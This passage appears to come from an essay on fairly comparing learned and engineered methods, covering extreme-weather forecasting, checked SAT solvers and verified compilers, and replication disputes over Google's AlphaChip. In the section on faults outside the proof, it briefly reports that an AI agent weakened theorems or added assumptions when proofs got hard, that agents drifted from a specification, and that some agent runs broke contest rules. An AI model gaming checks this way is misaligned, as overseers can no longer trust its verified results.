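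That result is less favourable to learning than the June one, perhaps because the two teams used different data. In their main comparison, the June team started the learned models from ERA5 and checked every forecast against it. ERA5 includes measurements taken up to nine hours after the forecast's start time, compared with three hours for the data HRES starts from. The June team found broadly similar results in a second comparison that used the European Centre's own analyses. The October team used those analyses throughout, a choice they say slightly favours HRES.

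The dilemma doesn't explain everything Zhang and colleagues found. They knew about it and ran a test that also counted false alarms. They shifted each model's forecasts up or down and measured the trade-off between catching records and raising false alarms. HRES had the better trade-off for all three kinds of record. In the main version of the test, though, they checked GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, so the two models were scored on different lists of records.

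### Choosing the score before seeing the results

A city can't choose a model for its heat warnings from these scores alone, because the choice depends on the consequences of a missed heat wave and of a false alarm.

By a rough calculation from the October counts, HRES forecast about 152 heat records for every 100 that occurred, with 53 hits and 99 false alarms. Aurora forecast about 38, with 27 hits and 11 false alarms. HRES therefore caught 26 more records but raised 88 more false alarms. If the city acts whenever its model forecasts a record, HRES is the better choice when a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For wind records, the factor is about 2.

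A city may well consider missing a heatwave ten times as bad as opening cooling centres unnecessarily, in which case it should choose HRES. A factory that shuts down at great expense before every forecast storm might prefer Aurora. The threshold-weighted score would be wrong for the city, because it penalises false alarms more heavily than misses.

The city could also act whenever Aurora forecasts a temperature within a degree of the record, which would catch more records but raise more false alarms. A fair trial should let both teams adjust their forecasts to the stated costs, using data from earlier years. The June study adjusted its forecasts using outcomes from the same year it tested, which no forecaster could do in advance. When the study instead adjusted HRES and Pangu-Weather using data from 2018 and 2019, the ranking mostly held for the hottest 1% of temperatures and similar extremes.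 But the adjusted forecasts generally fell further short of their potential as the thresholds became more extreme.

Lerch and colleagues advise matching the score to the forecasting task and suggest specifying it beforehand. Otherwise, researchers who calculate several scores can report whichever one favours their side, even without meaning to. Experimenters should fix the costs, the definition of an extreme event and the source of observations before running either method. They should also publish the counts of hits, misses and false alarms, so that readers with other costs can redo the calculation.

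### Forecasting probabilities

In the invented town, the most useful forecast is neither 36.6°C nor 42°C but a 10% chance of a record. Forecasters estimate such chances with an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in random choices made by the model. If 5 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated chance is 10%. The *Brier score* measures the quality of these estimates:

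average of (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. In the town, always giving 10% scores 0.09, always giving 0% scores 0.10 and always giving 100% scores 0.90. Exaggerating the danger no longer pays.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles from two learned models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022, at lead times from 12 hours to 5 days. The learned models forecast record heat better at every lead time and in every region tested, although WeatherGen's advantage was only 1% to 2% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. Three days ahead, WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

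Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles. A simple statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%. Weather services routinely make such corrections, so the uncorrected ensemble was a weak baseline. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than the learned models, partly because it predicted records too often.

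The result also depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. The European Centre's analyses contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead.

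To resolve this, they compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was again better than the physics-based ensemble's, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half. This is the strongest evidence for the learned models, since their developers had not trained them directly on those readings. Yet a town relying on either kind of ensemble would often get no warning of a record. About half of the records at the stations were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one.

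### Extrapolation and other kinds of extreme

In *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026), Zhang and a colleague, Sebastian Engelke, said they suspected that probabilistic models would also struggle to extrapolate. The results of Wessel and colleagues are evidence against this for record heat, but they cover only one year, and the European Centre has since improved its ensemble's resolution. Some of the "records" may also not have been new to the learned models. In the October comparison, for example, the lists of records ended in 2017, but Aurora and GraphCast had trained on some later data. A cleaner test would be to remove the most extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it could still forecast them.

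The evidence for learned models is weaker for wind. In the October comparison, the learned models missed at least 90% of wind records, while HRES missed 62%. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature. The June study favoured learned models for wind and rain, but its grid points were up to about 170 km apart. That is too coarse to show whether a particular valley will flood.

The most striking claims are about tropical cyclones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed to Louisiana. A single storm chosen afterwards is weak evidence, for the same reason that scoring only observed records is. A whole season is better evidence, and *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman,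 2025) reports that a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center found that DeepMind's ensemble beat every other computer model on both the paths and the strength of that year's Atlantic storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covers 178 cyclones, reports that two learned models had a larger advantage over the European ensemble near cyclones than across the globe.

Other learned models predict cyclones' paths well but badly underestimate their strength. *TCBench* (2026) found that an American physics-based ensemble was still among the best performers, and notes that ERA5, the usual training data, itself understates how strong cyclones are. The underestimation seems fixable. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) added a correction that takes little compute to one learned model, which made its strength forecasts competitive with the best in use. The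 model in *DaYu-TC* (2026), trained with extra emphasis on extremes, had 6% to 22% less error than other learned models in five-day forecasts of maximum wind, though it was tested on only 16 cyclones.

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center blend the best learned and physics-based models rather than choosing one approach. To help them, a trial should measure how much removing each model worsens the blend.

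## Comparing systems whose output is checked before use

A program can check some outputs, such as delivery schedules and mathematical proofs, against a specification before anyone relies on them. An answer that violates the specification then wastes only time and money, so experimenters have to measure something other than how often a system is wrong.

### Cost per accepted answer

Suppose a system keeps trying a problem until the checker accepts an answer. If each attempt costs *c*, each check costs *k*, and each attempt has an independent probability *p* of being right, an accepted answer costs on average

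(*c* + *k*) / *p*.

In a hypothetical case where each check costs 10 cents, a language model that costs $1 per attempt and is right 20% of the time costs $5.50 per accepted answer. An engineered solver that costs $6 per attempt and is right 99% of the time costs $6.16 per accepted answer, so the less accurate model is cheaper.

In practice, repeated attempts at the same problem are rarely independent, since a model that fails once may fail every time. Experimenters should therefore give each system the same budget per problem, then count how many problems it solves and how many it leaves unanswered.

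They also need to know what gets past the checker. If the checker wrongly accepts a share *m* of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*m* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

With *m* at one in 1,000, about 0.4% of the model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 0.001% of the solver's. The same flaw in the checker produces an error rate about 400 times higher for the model because the model submits many more wrong answers.

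### How a program checks a "yes" or a "no"

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver, for example, decides whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Chip designers use SAT solvers to check whether any input makes two versions of a circuit behave differently. If the solver wrongly reports that no input does, a faulty chip could go into production.

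A "yes" is easy to check. The solver has to supply the values, and the checker substitutes them into the formula. A "no" is harder, because it covers every possible combination of values, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. The solver therefore has to write a proof. Take a formula with four conditions:

- *a* or *b*
- *a* or not *b*
- not *a* or *b*
- not *a* or not *b*

The proof's first step is that *a* must be true. To check this, the checker sets *a* to false. The first condition then forces *b* to be true and the second forces it to be false, which is a contradiction. But if *a* is true, the last two conditions contradict each other in the same way, so the answer is "no". In some proof formats, each step lists the earlier conditions it depends on, so a small program can check the proof without searching.

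In the main track of the annual SAT Competition, a solver that answers "satisfiable" must supply values for the variables, and one that answers "unsatisfiable" must supply a proof file. A solver may also answer "unknown". According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, an unsolved problem is scored as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit. By contrast, the organisers of PB'26 (2026), a competition for a related kind of solver, warn that its "unsatisfiable" answers are unreliable because the only check is that no other solver found a solution.

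### The price of checking

Checking takes time and can rule out useful tools. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports the contest results of Mallob, a solver that runs on many processors at once. Its fast version, Quick, won the 2026 parallel track by solving 300 problems to the runner-up's 282. The team also entered Safe, a version that checks its reasoning as it runs, but it did markedly worse.

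Checking accounts for only part of the gap between Safe and Quick. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* that Safe uses a different solver because its checker needs a particular kind of proof. Safe also lacks the tool that Quick uses to exploit symmetries in a formula. Users who want checked answers today have to give up those tools, but developers could reduce that loss by adding proof output to more of them.

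In *Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving*, Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues (2026) found that checking added less than 33% to the running time on average, on up to 1,216 processor cores. A small checker runs beside each copy of the solver and verifies every deduction. When one copy passes a deduction to another, the deduction carries a code that only the trusted programs can compute, so a faulty solver or network can't introduce a false one undetected. The trusted programs total fewer than 2,000 lines. But this method doesn't save a proof, so an outsider can't easily verify the answer later.

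In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write separate solvers for 189 families of SAT problems, such as placing rooks on a chessboard. The model could use 80% of each family's problems to develop its solvers, and the researchers tested them on the rest. The baseline was whichever of four recent contest winners had done best on the development problems.

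By a score based on the contest's, the new solvers were on average 12 times better than the baseline when the researchers ignored checking time, and 5 times better when they included it for both. In one family, including checking time took the new solver from 917 times better to 3.6 times worse, so a trial that timed only the solvers would have picked the wrong one. This happened because the new solver had a quick way of generating proofs that were slow to check.

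### Solvers that language models improved or wrote

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which Claude models repeatedly edited SAT solvers. It started with five solvers from the 2024 contest and ran for about 70 rounds. In each round, the models planned a change and edited the code. The system rejected versions that crashed, gave wrong answers or wrote invalid proofs, and ran the others on the 400 problems from that contest.

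Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 contest's problems. Three SATLUTION solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of them, compared with 334 for the contest's winner and 331 for the runner-up. Using a later year's problems was a sensible precaution, and all the solvers ran on the same computers. But the researchers, from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, ran this test themselves rather than entering the contest.

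The SATLUTION paper also doesn't state how those three solvers were chosen from the roughly 70 versions. If they were chosen by their 2025 scores, luck would account for part of SATLUTION's 13-problem lead over the contest winner. If 46 usable versions were equally good, and chance spread their scores with a standard deviation of 4 problems, the best would score about 9 problems above the average. Choosing one version by its 2024 results before running the 2025 test would have removed this doubt.

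The result also does not clearly show that AI outperformed people. Yu and colleagues wrote the verifier by hand, and they directed the models' strategy in later rounds because the system often struggled when it ran fully automatically. Their reported cost of under $20,000 covers computing and model use but not their own time. They also call the 2025 winner human-designed, but Green and colleagues list it among the solvers that developers improved with language models.

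The 2026 contest was a more independent test. Green and colleagues combined more than 100 of their early specialised solvers into a single program, which won the contest's SAT track, though another solver won overall.

A solver can give good answers without producing proofs that pass a check. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a solver for formulas that include equations and unknown functions. It solved 7,468 benchmark problems, nearly as many as the 7,500 solved by z3, a leading conventional solver. Janota and Olšák also asked for a Lean proof each time the solver reported that a formula could not be satisfied. Of 4,169 attempts, 285 (7%) passed. Most of the others failed because Lean's automatic tools could not complete a step or ran out of time.

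Janota and Olšák found no false proofs, so the failures aren't evidence that the solver's answers were wrong. But if those 4,169 were all of its "no" answers, it would have solved about 3,600 problems instead of 7,468 in a contest that required proofs. Janota and Olšák did not ask z3 for Lean proofs, so its score under the same rule is unknown. The new solver also relied on an existing SAT solver written by people. A newer model might write better proofs.

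### Compilers and mathematical proofs

A developer can also prove a program correct once instead of checking each output. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that combines the two approaches. Claude wrote the compiler, Axon, over 34 days under Rinard's supervision. Axon compiles a small language similar to Fortran. Claude proved in Lean that the basic translation is correct for every valid program, but did not prove the optimizations. Each time an optimization runs, it has to produce a justification for its changes, which a verified checker then checks.

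One early optimization relied on the assumption that if a loop sets a variable to a constant, the variable keeps that value throughout the loop. This is false when the loop sets it to two different constants. The checker rejected the optimization for such loops and allowed it elsewhere. After a rejection, Axon uses the unoptimized code, so the user still gets a correct answer, but more slowly. Engineers could use the same arrangement wherever they have a slow but safe alternative.

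Axon's programs took on average 2.18 times as long to run as those from a standard Fortran compiler with optimization turned on. Part of the difference comes from safety checks that the Fortran programs leave out. Compiling was also slower, taking 103 seconds instead of 0.14 in the worst case.

Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes a more expensive project. Solidus is a planned compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, where a compiler bug contributed to a theft of more than $50 million in 2023. AI agents worked on Solidus for over 1,700 hours, at a cost of about $150,000. So far they have verified only the second half, which turns an intermediate language into machine instructions. The first half, which will translate Solidity itself, has not been built. The verified half produces almost three times as much code as the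 usual compiler. Its proof guarantees that any output is correct, but not that the compiler will always produce output. Axon's proof guarantees both.

The same division of labour has produced major results in mathematics. Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This solves half of a Millennium Prize problem; the other half was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but added in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on.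 On November 24 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations. Decades of earlier work had brought the exponent down only to about 2.37. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, which OpenAI had published in October, and that the November paper includes a Lean formalization of the exponent.

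### Faults outside the proof

Computer-checked proofs can leave dangerous faults in the software around the proven code. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. They proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer removed the theorems to hide from Claude that the code was verified, then had Claude attack it.

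Claude ran about 105 million tests and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the unverified code that reads archive files, and a more serious fault in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If a malicious file sets *n* to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. A 156-byte file could trigger this fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

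The theorem remains true, because it describes the program as Lean defines it rather than what a particular computer does. On its own, it is a modest guarantee, since a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

Axon had similar gaps. Its compiled programs used a processor register that Apple's operating system reserves. A test found this bug, but Rinard notes that a proof could easily have missed it, because the formal model described the processor but not the operating system. The model also rounds twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, while the real processor rounds once, so the last digits of a result can differ from what the proof predicts.

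Whoever writes a proof can also create gaps by changing what has to be proved. When a proof became difficult, Rinard's agent sometimes weakened the theorem or added assumptions. Paradigm had people decide which changes to the specification were acceptable, because agents that decided for themselves tended to drift from its purpose. Paradigm now invites the public to look for differences between its specification of Solidity and the language's actual behaviour. An experiment also needs a specification that the competitors can't change and outsiders who search it for mistakes.

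### Who gets the credit

Supporters of learning can say that a model did the work in all these cases. Rinard didn't examine Axon's verified code or proofs, and nobody at Paradigm wrote or read a line of Solidus. The first version of CompCert took about two person-years. Axon, which has a similar number of lines of code, took 34 days, though its language is much simpler.

Supporters of engineering can reply that the finished solvers and compilers are ordinary programs that people trust because of a specification and a small checker. The models also drew heavily on human engineering. Green and colleagues found that their solvers relied on published algorithms rather than new ones.

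Axon and the SAT solvers, like Claude's C compiler, are engineered methods written by learned models. Both sides are right about them, since learned models build the systems and engineered code computes and checks the answers. These systems are good evidence that AI can make verified software cheaper, which helps proposals for controlling AI that depend on such software.

These studies also can't show how much it matters whether a model or a person wrote the system, because the systems they compared always differed in other ways too. Green and colleagues compared specialised solvers written by a model with general solvers written mostly by people. Human experts might have achieved the same gains by specialising, though probably not for $37 per solver, the average cost of the model-written ones.

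### Varying the author and the checker separately

A better experiment would test both learned and engineered systems with and without the checker. In the invented results below, each system attempts 1,000 problems on the same budget. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer that someone uses loses 50, and a missing answer scores 0. The checker catches every wrong answer but uses part of the budget.

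| What produces the answer | No checker: right / wrong / none | Score | With checker: right / none | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver written by people | 800 / 1 / 199 | 750 | 760 / 240 | 760 |
| Solver written by a model | 900 / 10 / 90 | 400 | 780 / 220 | 780 |
| Model answering directly | 700 / 200 / 100 | −9,300 | 650 / 350 | 650 |

Someone who compared only the unchecked human-written solver with the checked model-written one would see a 30-point gain and could credit either the model or the checker. The full table shows that replacing the human author with a model loses 350 points without the checker and gains 20 with it, so in this example the model's work is valuable only because the checker removes its mistakes.

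People outside the competing teams should write the specification and the checker, and use the same ones for every system. Each author should prepare separate entries for the two conditions and know whether checking time counts, since otherwise a solver may produce proofs that are slow to check. Human authors should have the same chance to specialise as models do, and the budget for a model should include the time of the people supervising it. Each kind of author should produce several independent systems, because a single good compiler could be the result of luck.

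After the test, the experimenters can use the checker to grade the answers from the unchecked condition. They should also give the checker some answers they know to be wrong, and judge a random sample of accepted answers by other means, such as running compiled programs on real machines. They should look for cheating too. Green and colleagues audited every transcript and every solver their agents wrote, found that seven runs had broken the rules, and repeated those runs.

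### Where no adequate specification exists

Checking output before use works only if someone can state what a correct answer is and a program can test for it in time. Sometimes people can specify only part of what matters. For example, a checker can confirm that a drug pump's dose is below a safe limit, but not that the patient needs the drug. The checker then rules out some disastrous errors, and experimenters have to measure the rest as they would for an unchecked system, by testing it on new cases and counting rare, severe errors separately.

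Even a precise specification may describe the wrong thing. If an engineer makes a mistake when turning a circuit into a SAT formula, the checker will correctly confirm an answer about a different circuit. Using the same checker for both methods won't reveal the mistake, because both will pass. For tasks such as recognising a pedestrian, where nobody has written an adequate specification, a checker has nothing to compare the answer with.

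## Independent replication

When a program checks an answer against a specification, people can rely on the answer without trusting whoever produced it. But no program can check the claim that one method is better than another, and the researchers who make such claims have often built one of the methods. The best safeguard is therefore *independent replication*, in which people who neither built nor profit from either method repeat the comparison.

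### Three ways to repeat a comparison

The easiest way to replicate an experiment is to rerun the original code on the original data. If the numbers differ, the published account left something out or contains an error. Even if they match, the original comparison may still be unfair. For example, rerunning Orcetra's first comparison would have reproduced both its lead and the unenforced time limit that accounted for much of it.

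Researchers can also rebuild a method from its published description, which can expose bugs in the original code and gaps in the description. But if the rebuilt version does worse, the mistake may be in either version.

The last way is to test the claim on new problems. This test matters most to anyone deciding whether to use the method. A failure doesn't prove the original result wrong, because the method may work only on problems like the original ones.

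Many published claims fail at the first step, which is reproducing the reported results. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 neural networks for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. With reasonable effort, they could reproduce only seven. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of those seven. The other 11 may have worked as described, but outsiders couldn't tell. The simple methods also learn from data, so the study is evidence about the quality of published comparisons rather than about engineered methods.

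### Google's claim about chip layouts

The longest dispute of this kind between a learned method and engineered ones concerns the layout of computer chips. A chip contains large blocks called *macros*, such as memory arrays, among many small logic cells. The positions of the macros affect how much wire the chip needs and how quickly signals arrive.

In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a network trained by reinforcement learning could produce layouts as good as or better than human experts' in under six hours. Google now calls the method AlphaChip. The network places macros one at a time, and conventional software then positions the small cells. Training rewards layouts with a low *proxy cost*, which outside testers calculated as

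wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Density measures how crowded the fullest parts of the chip are, and congestion measures how many wires must run through the same space. The formula stands in for final wire length, power use and timing, which engineers can measure only after much more design work.

Outsiders couldn't simply rerun the experiment, because the code Google released in January 2022 didn't include the chip designs behind its main results, and two important components came only as compiled programs. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues ran Google's code, worked out what the compiled parts did, and tested the method on public designs.

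One of their baselines was simulated annealing, an engineered method from the 1980s. It repeatedly swaps or shifts macros and keeps the changes that lower the cost. Early on, it also keeps some that raise it, so it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre layout. Annealing achieved a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip on four of six modern designs and on all 17 in an older public set. Human experts also beat AlphaChip on the final measurements of the larger designs.

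Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had not run the method described in *Nature*. Goldie and Mirhoseini were the *Nature* paper's lead authors. They objected mainly that the test left out AlphaChip's pre-training on other chip blocks, which they compared to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that Cheng and colleagues had used too little computing power, stopped training too early and tested on outdated chip technologies.

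| Setting | *Nature* paper | 2023 test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 Google blocks | None | Google's released weights, from 20 Google blocks |
| Programs collecting practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The objection about pre-training was strong, because learning from earlier chips is the method's main selling point. But Google had not released any pre-trained weights by 2023, and according to its own instructions, training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the paper's.

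### The updated test

Google released pre-trained weights in August 2024. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used them in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They also raised the maximum number of training rounds from 200 to 400 and repeated runs that failed to converge.

They still used half as many graphics processors and collecting programs as Google. They justified this with a later paper by Google researchers. In that paper, extra collectors only made training faster, and the best results came from eight graphics processors, the most tested. They also passed a useful check on Ariane, a processor core and the only 7 nm design Google has released. Their AlphaChip run reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 from Google's published run. Annealing reached 0.750 and needed an estimated 14% less wire.

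The annealing baseline was stronger than before. It ran 80 searches in parallel and periodically replaced the worst ones with copies of the best eight. It used a quarter as many processor threads as the 2023 version.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the methods on three circuits, each in three chip technologies. Annealing needed less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip on seven of the nine designs and had a lower proxy cost on six. By their count, AlphaChip had better timing than annealing on six of the nine. On the two larger circuits, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases. The table gives results for two circuits in an open 7 nm technology. "Late signals" is the total time by which signals miss their deadlines.

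| Method | Ariane: wire (m) | Ariane: late signals (ns) | BlackParrot: wire (m) | BlackParrot: late signals (ns) | BlackParrot: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 | 105 | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 | 141 | 7.27 | 425 | 10 |
| RePlAce (academic software) | 0.92 | 124 | 6.72 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Cadence's commercial software | 0.84 | 146 | 6.10 | 240 | 0.7 |
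| Human expert | 1.18 | 82 | 6.52 | 357 | Under 12 |

AlphaChip did respectably on Ariane, the smaller circuit, but came last on BlackParrot by both measures. The timing results for Ariane are less reliable than they look, because they come from single runs. When Cheng and colleagues ran annealing ten times with different random seeds, the late signals ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds and averaged 94, so the annealing figure in the table was the worst of the ten. Nine runs of AlphaChip without pre-training ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds and averaged 160. Cheng and colleagues didn't repeat the pre-trained version, so its advantage over annealing on Ariane's timing may be luck.

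AlphaChip's training was also unstable. Of two runs with the same design, settings, seed and machine, one could converge while the other failed. Google has said that it uses AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros, so Cheng and colleagues made a 532-macro design out of four copies of Ariane. AlphaChip failed on this design when trained from scratch, but succeeded after 189 hours when it started from Google's pre-trained weights. Pre-training therefore mattered a great deal here, as Goldie and colleagues had argued it would, but annealing still did better, taking 10 hours and using about 12% less wire.

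The updated test also weakened one of the team's own criticisms. In 2023 they had reported that AlphaChip's layouts needed 7% to 10% less wire when commercial software first suggested rough positions for everything, a step that the *Nature* paper didn't mention. Goldie and colleagues called that experiment contrived and reported that removing the step did no harm. With newer code and a different version of Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found no benefit from it either.

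These results are good evidence against the claim that AlphaChip, as published in 2021, generally beats engineered methods, but weaker evidence about what Google uses now. Goldie and colleagues recommend placing the small cells with DREAMPlace, a newer engineered program. Cheng and colleagues left that option out of their main comparison to test the original claim.

### Google's evidence

Google's strongest public argument for AlphaChip is that it uses the method to design its own chips. According to Goldie and colleagues, three successive generations of Google's AI processors used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts. The chipmaker MediaTek has announced that it extended the method for its own designs. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) suggests that Google may be using an inferior in-house method on blocks where layout matters little. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the chips are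 a multi-billion-dollar project that matters far more to Google than a research paper.

Google probably wouldn't knowingly harm its chips for the sake of a paper, but production use shows only that the layouts are good enough to manufacture. To show that they are better than layouts from annealing or current commercial software, Google would have to publish what those methods produced for the same blocks.

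Google ran such a comparison in May 2020. For each of 20 Google blocks, the engineer responsible ranked layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time, and one as lopsided as 15 to 1 far less often. Blind ranking by the people who have to use the layouts is an excellent design. But Google has released neither the blocks nor the layouts, and outsiders can't check how well it set up the commercial programs. Goldie and colleagues explain that the vendors' licences prohibit public comparisons.

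A second Google team also replicated the *Nature* results before the company released the code. That makes a simple coding error less likely, but the team worked for the same company, and its replication doesn't show outsiders whether the baselines were strong.

Another group of Google researchers tested AlphaChip on the company's private blocks. Markov, who was one of them, reports that annealing gave better results and that pre-training helped little. Google declined to publish their paper. Goldie and colleagues say an internal committee found that the experiments didn't support the paper's conclusions, and that AlphaChip beat the group's annealing baseline when run properly. Both accounts come from participants, and the data needed to decide between them remain private.

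Markov also objects that the six hours excluded pre-training, that the main results in the *Nature* paper covered only five blocks, and that the paper didn't describe the human experts' qualifications or effort. He suspects that Google pre-trained AlphaChip on earlier versions of the test blocks. Goldie and colleagues deny any leakage. Pre-training on earlier versions would be a sensible way to speed up chip revisions, but it would support a much narrower claim than Google made.

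### Who had something to gain

Few of the people in this dispute are fully independent. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own invention, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company that applies AI to chip design. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and helped write one of the two critical studies that *The False Dawn* relies on. Goldie and colleagues complain that Markov concealed both facts, but the April 2024 version of *The False Dawn* discloses them.

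Kahng was a senior member of the team that ran the 2023 and updated tests. He also helped create RePlAce, one of the rival programs, and supervised Markov's doctorate. But he initially supported the Google paper. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* reports that he reviewed the paper for *Nature* and praised it in an accompanying article, then withdrew the article in 2023 after changing his mind.

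A researcher at Google also made internal accusations of fraud. Google dismissed the researcher, who then sued. Goldie and colleagues cite a court filing in which a Google investigator states that the researcher admitted having no evidence of fraud. *Nature* investigated the paper and in 2024 published an addendum rather than a retraction. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's view that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Such an investigation can clear researchers of misconduct without establishing that their method is the best available.

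Researchers' interests in a result justify checking their work but not dismissing it. Cheng and colleagues published their code, and a reviewer and at least two other research groups have reproduced their annealing results. However, Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times in 2024 for the processed circuit files behind the 2023 results and never received them. Cheng's team now says all the code and data for the updated study are public.

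As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outsiders who had published a reproduction of Google's claims. Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public test circuits and didn't get them, according to the magazine's article *Updates Spark Uproar*. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that people can't say the claims are wrong, but that Google could have published such results.

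### Chip placement in 2026

More recent work has widened the dispute beyond Google. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* reports that six AI-based methods produced unsatisfactory final results on 20 circuits. In a 2026 conference talk, *Benchmarker* (Rana, Bacchav and colleagues, 2026), Patrick Madden described two irreconcilable scores for one learned method, ChiPFormer. A 2023 paper gave its wire length as 1.67 and a 2025 paper gave it as 3.35, which are 22% below and 56% above RePlAce's confirmed result of about 2.15. Measuring the finished layouts would settle the question, but they are not available.

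Engineered baselines have improved too. In 2026 the chip-design company Partcl and the trading firm Hudson River Trading ran a contest on the 17 older circuits from the 2023 study. naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT* describes the winning entry, which generates varied starting layouts, moves blocks and keeps only changes that lower the proxy cost. Its average proxy cost was 0.95. On the same circuits in the 2023 study, AlphaChip's code without pre-training averaged 2.43, annealing 2.13 and RePlAce 1.46. If the scores are comparable, engineered search can do much better than the annealing that beat AlphaChip.

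But a low proxy cost doesn't guarantee a good chip. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts by proxy cost and by final measurements. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for wire length and only 0.09 for late signals. The contest's winners also tuned their program on the 17 public circuits that determined their score.

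### Contests with hidden answers

An organised contest can prevent much of this trouble, because people outside the competing teams choose the problems and score the answers. In 2001, Madden found that published results for chip placement made no sense when compared. He asked a dozen research groups how they had measured their results, and all said they had used the standard method, although no standard method existed. Differences in file formats alone could change a score fourfold. Annual contests began in 2005, with independent experts checking every result, and Madden credits the contests with rapid progress and much more reliable numbers.

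The best-known scientific contest of this kind is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories give the organisers molecular structures that they have worked out but not yet published. Teams receive only each molecule's sequence, so they cannot tune their methods to the answers, and independent assessors score their predictions. AlphaFold 2's success in the 2020 round persuaded many scientists quickly, partly because DeepMind had no control over the test.

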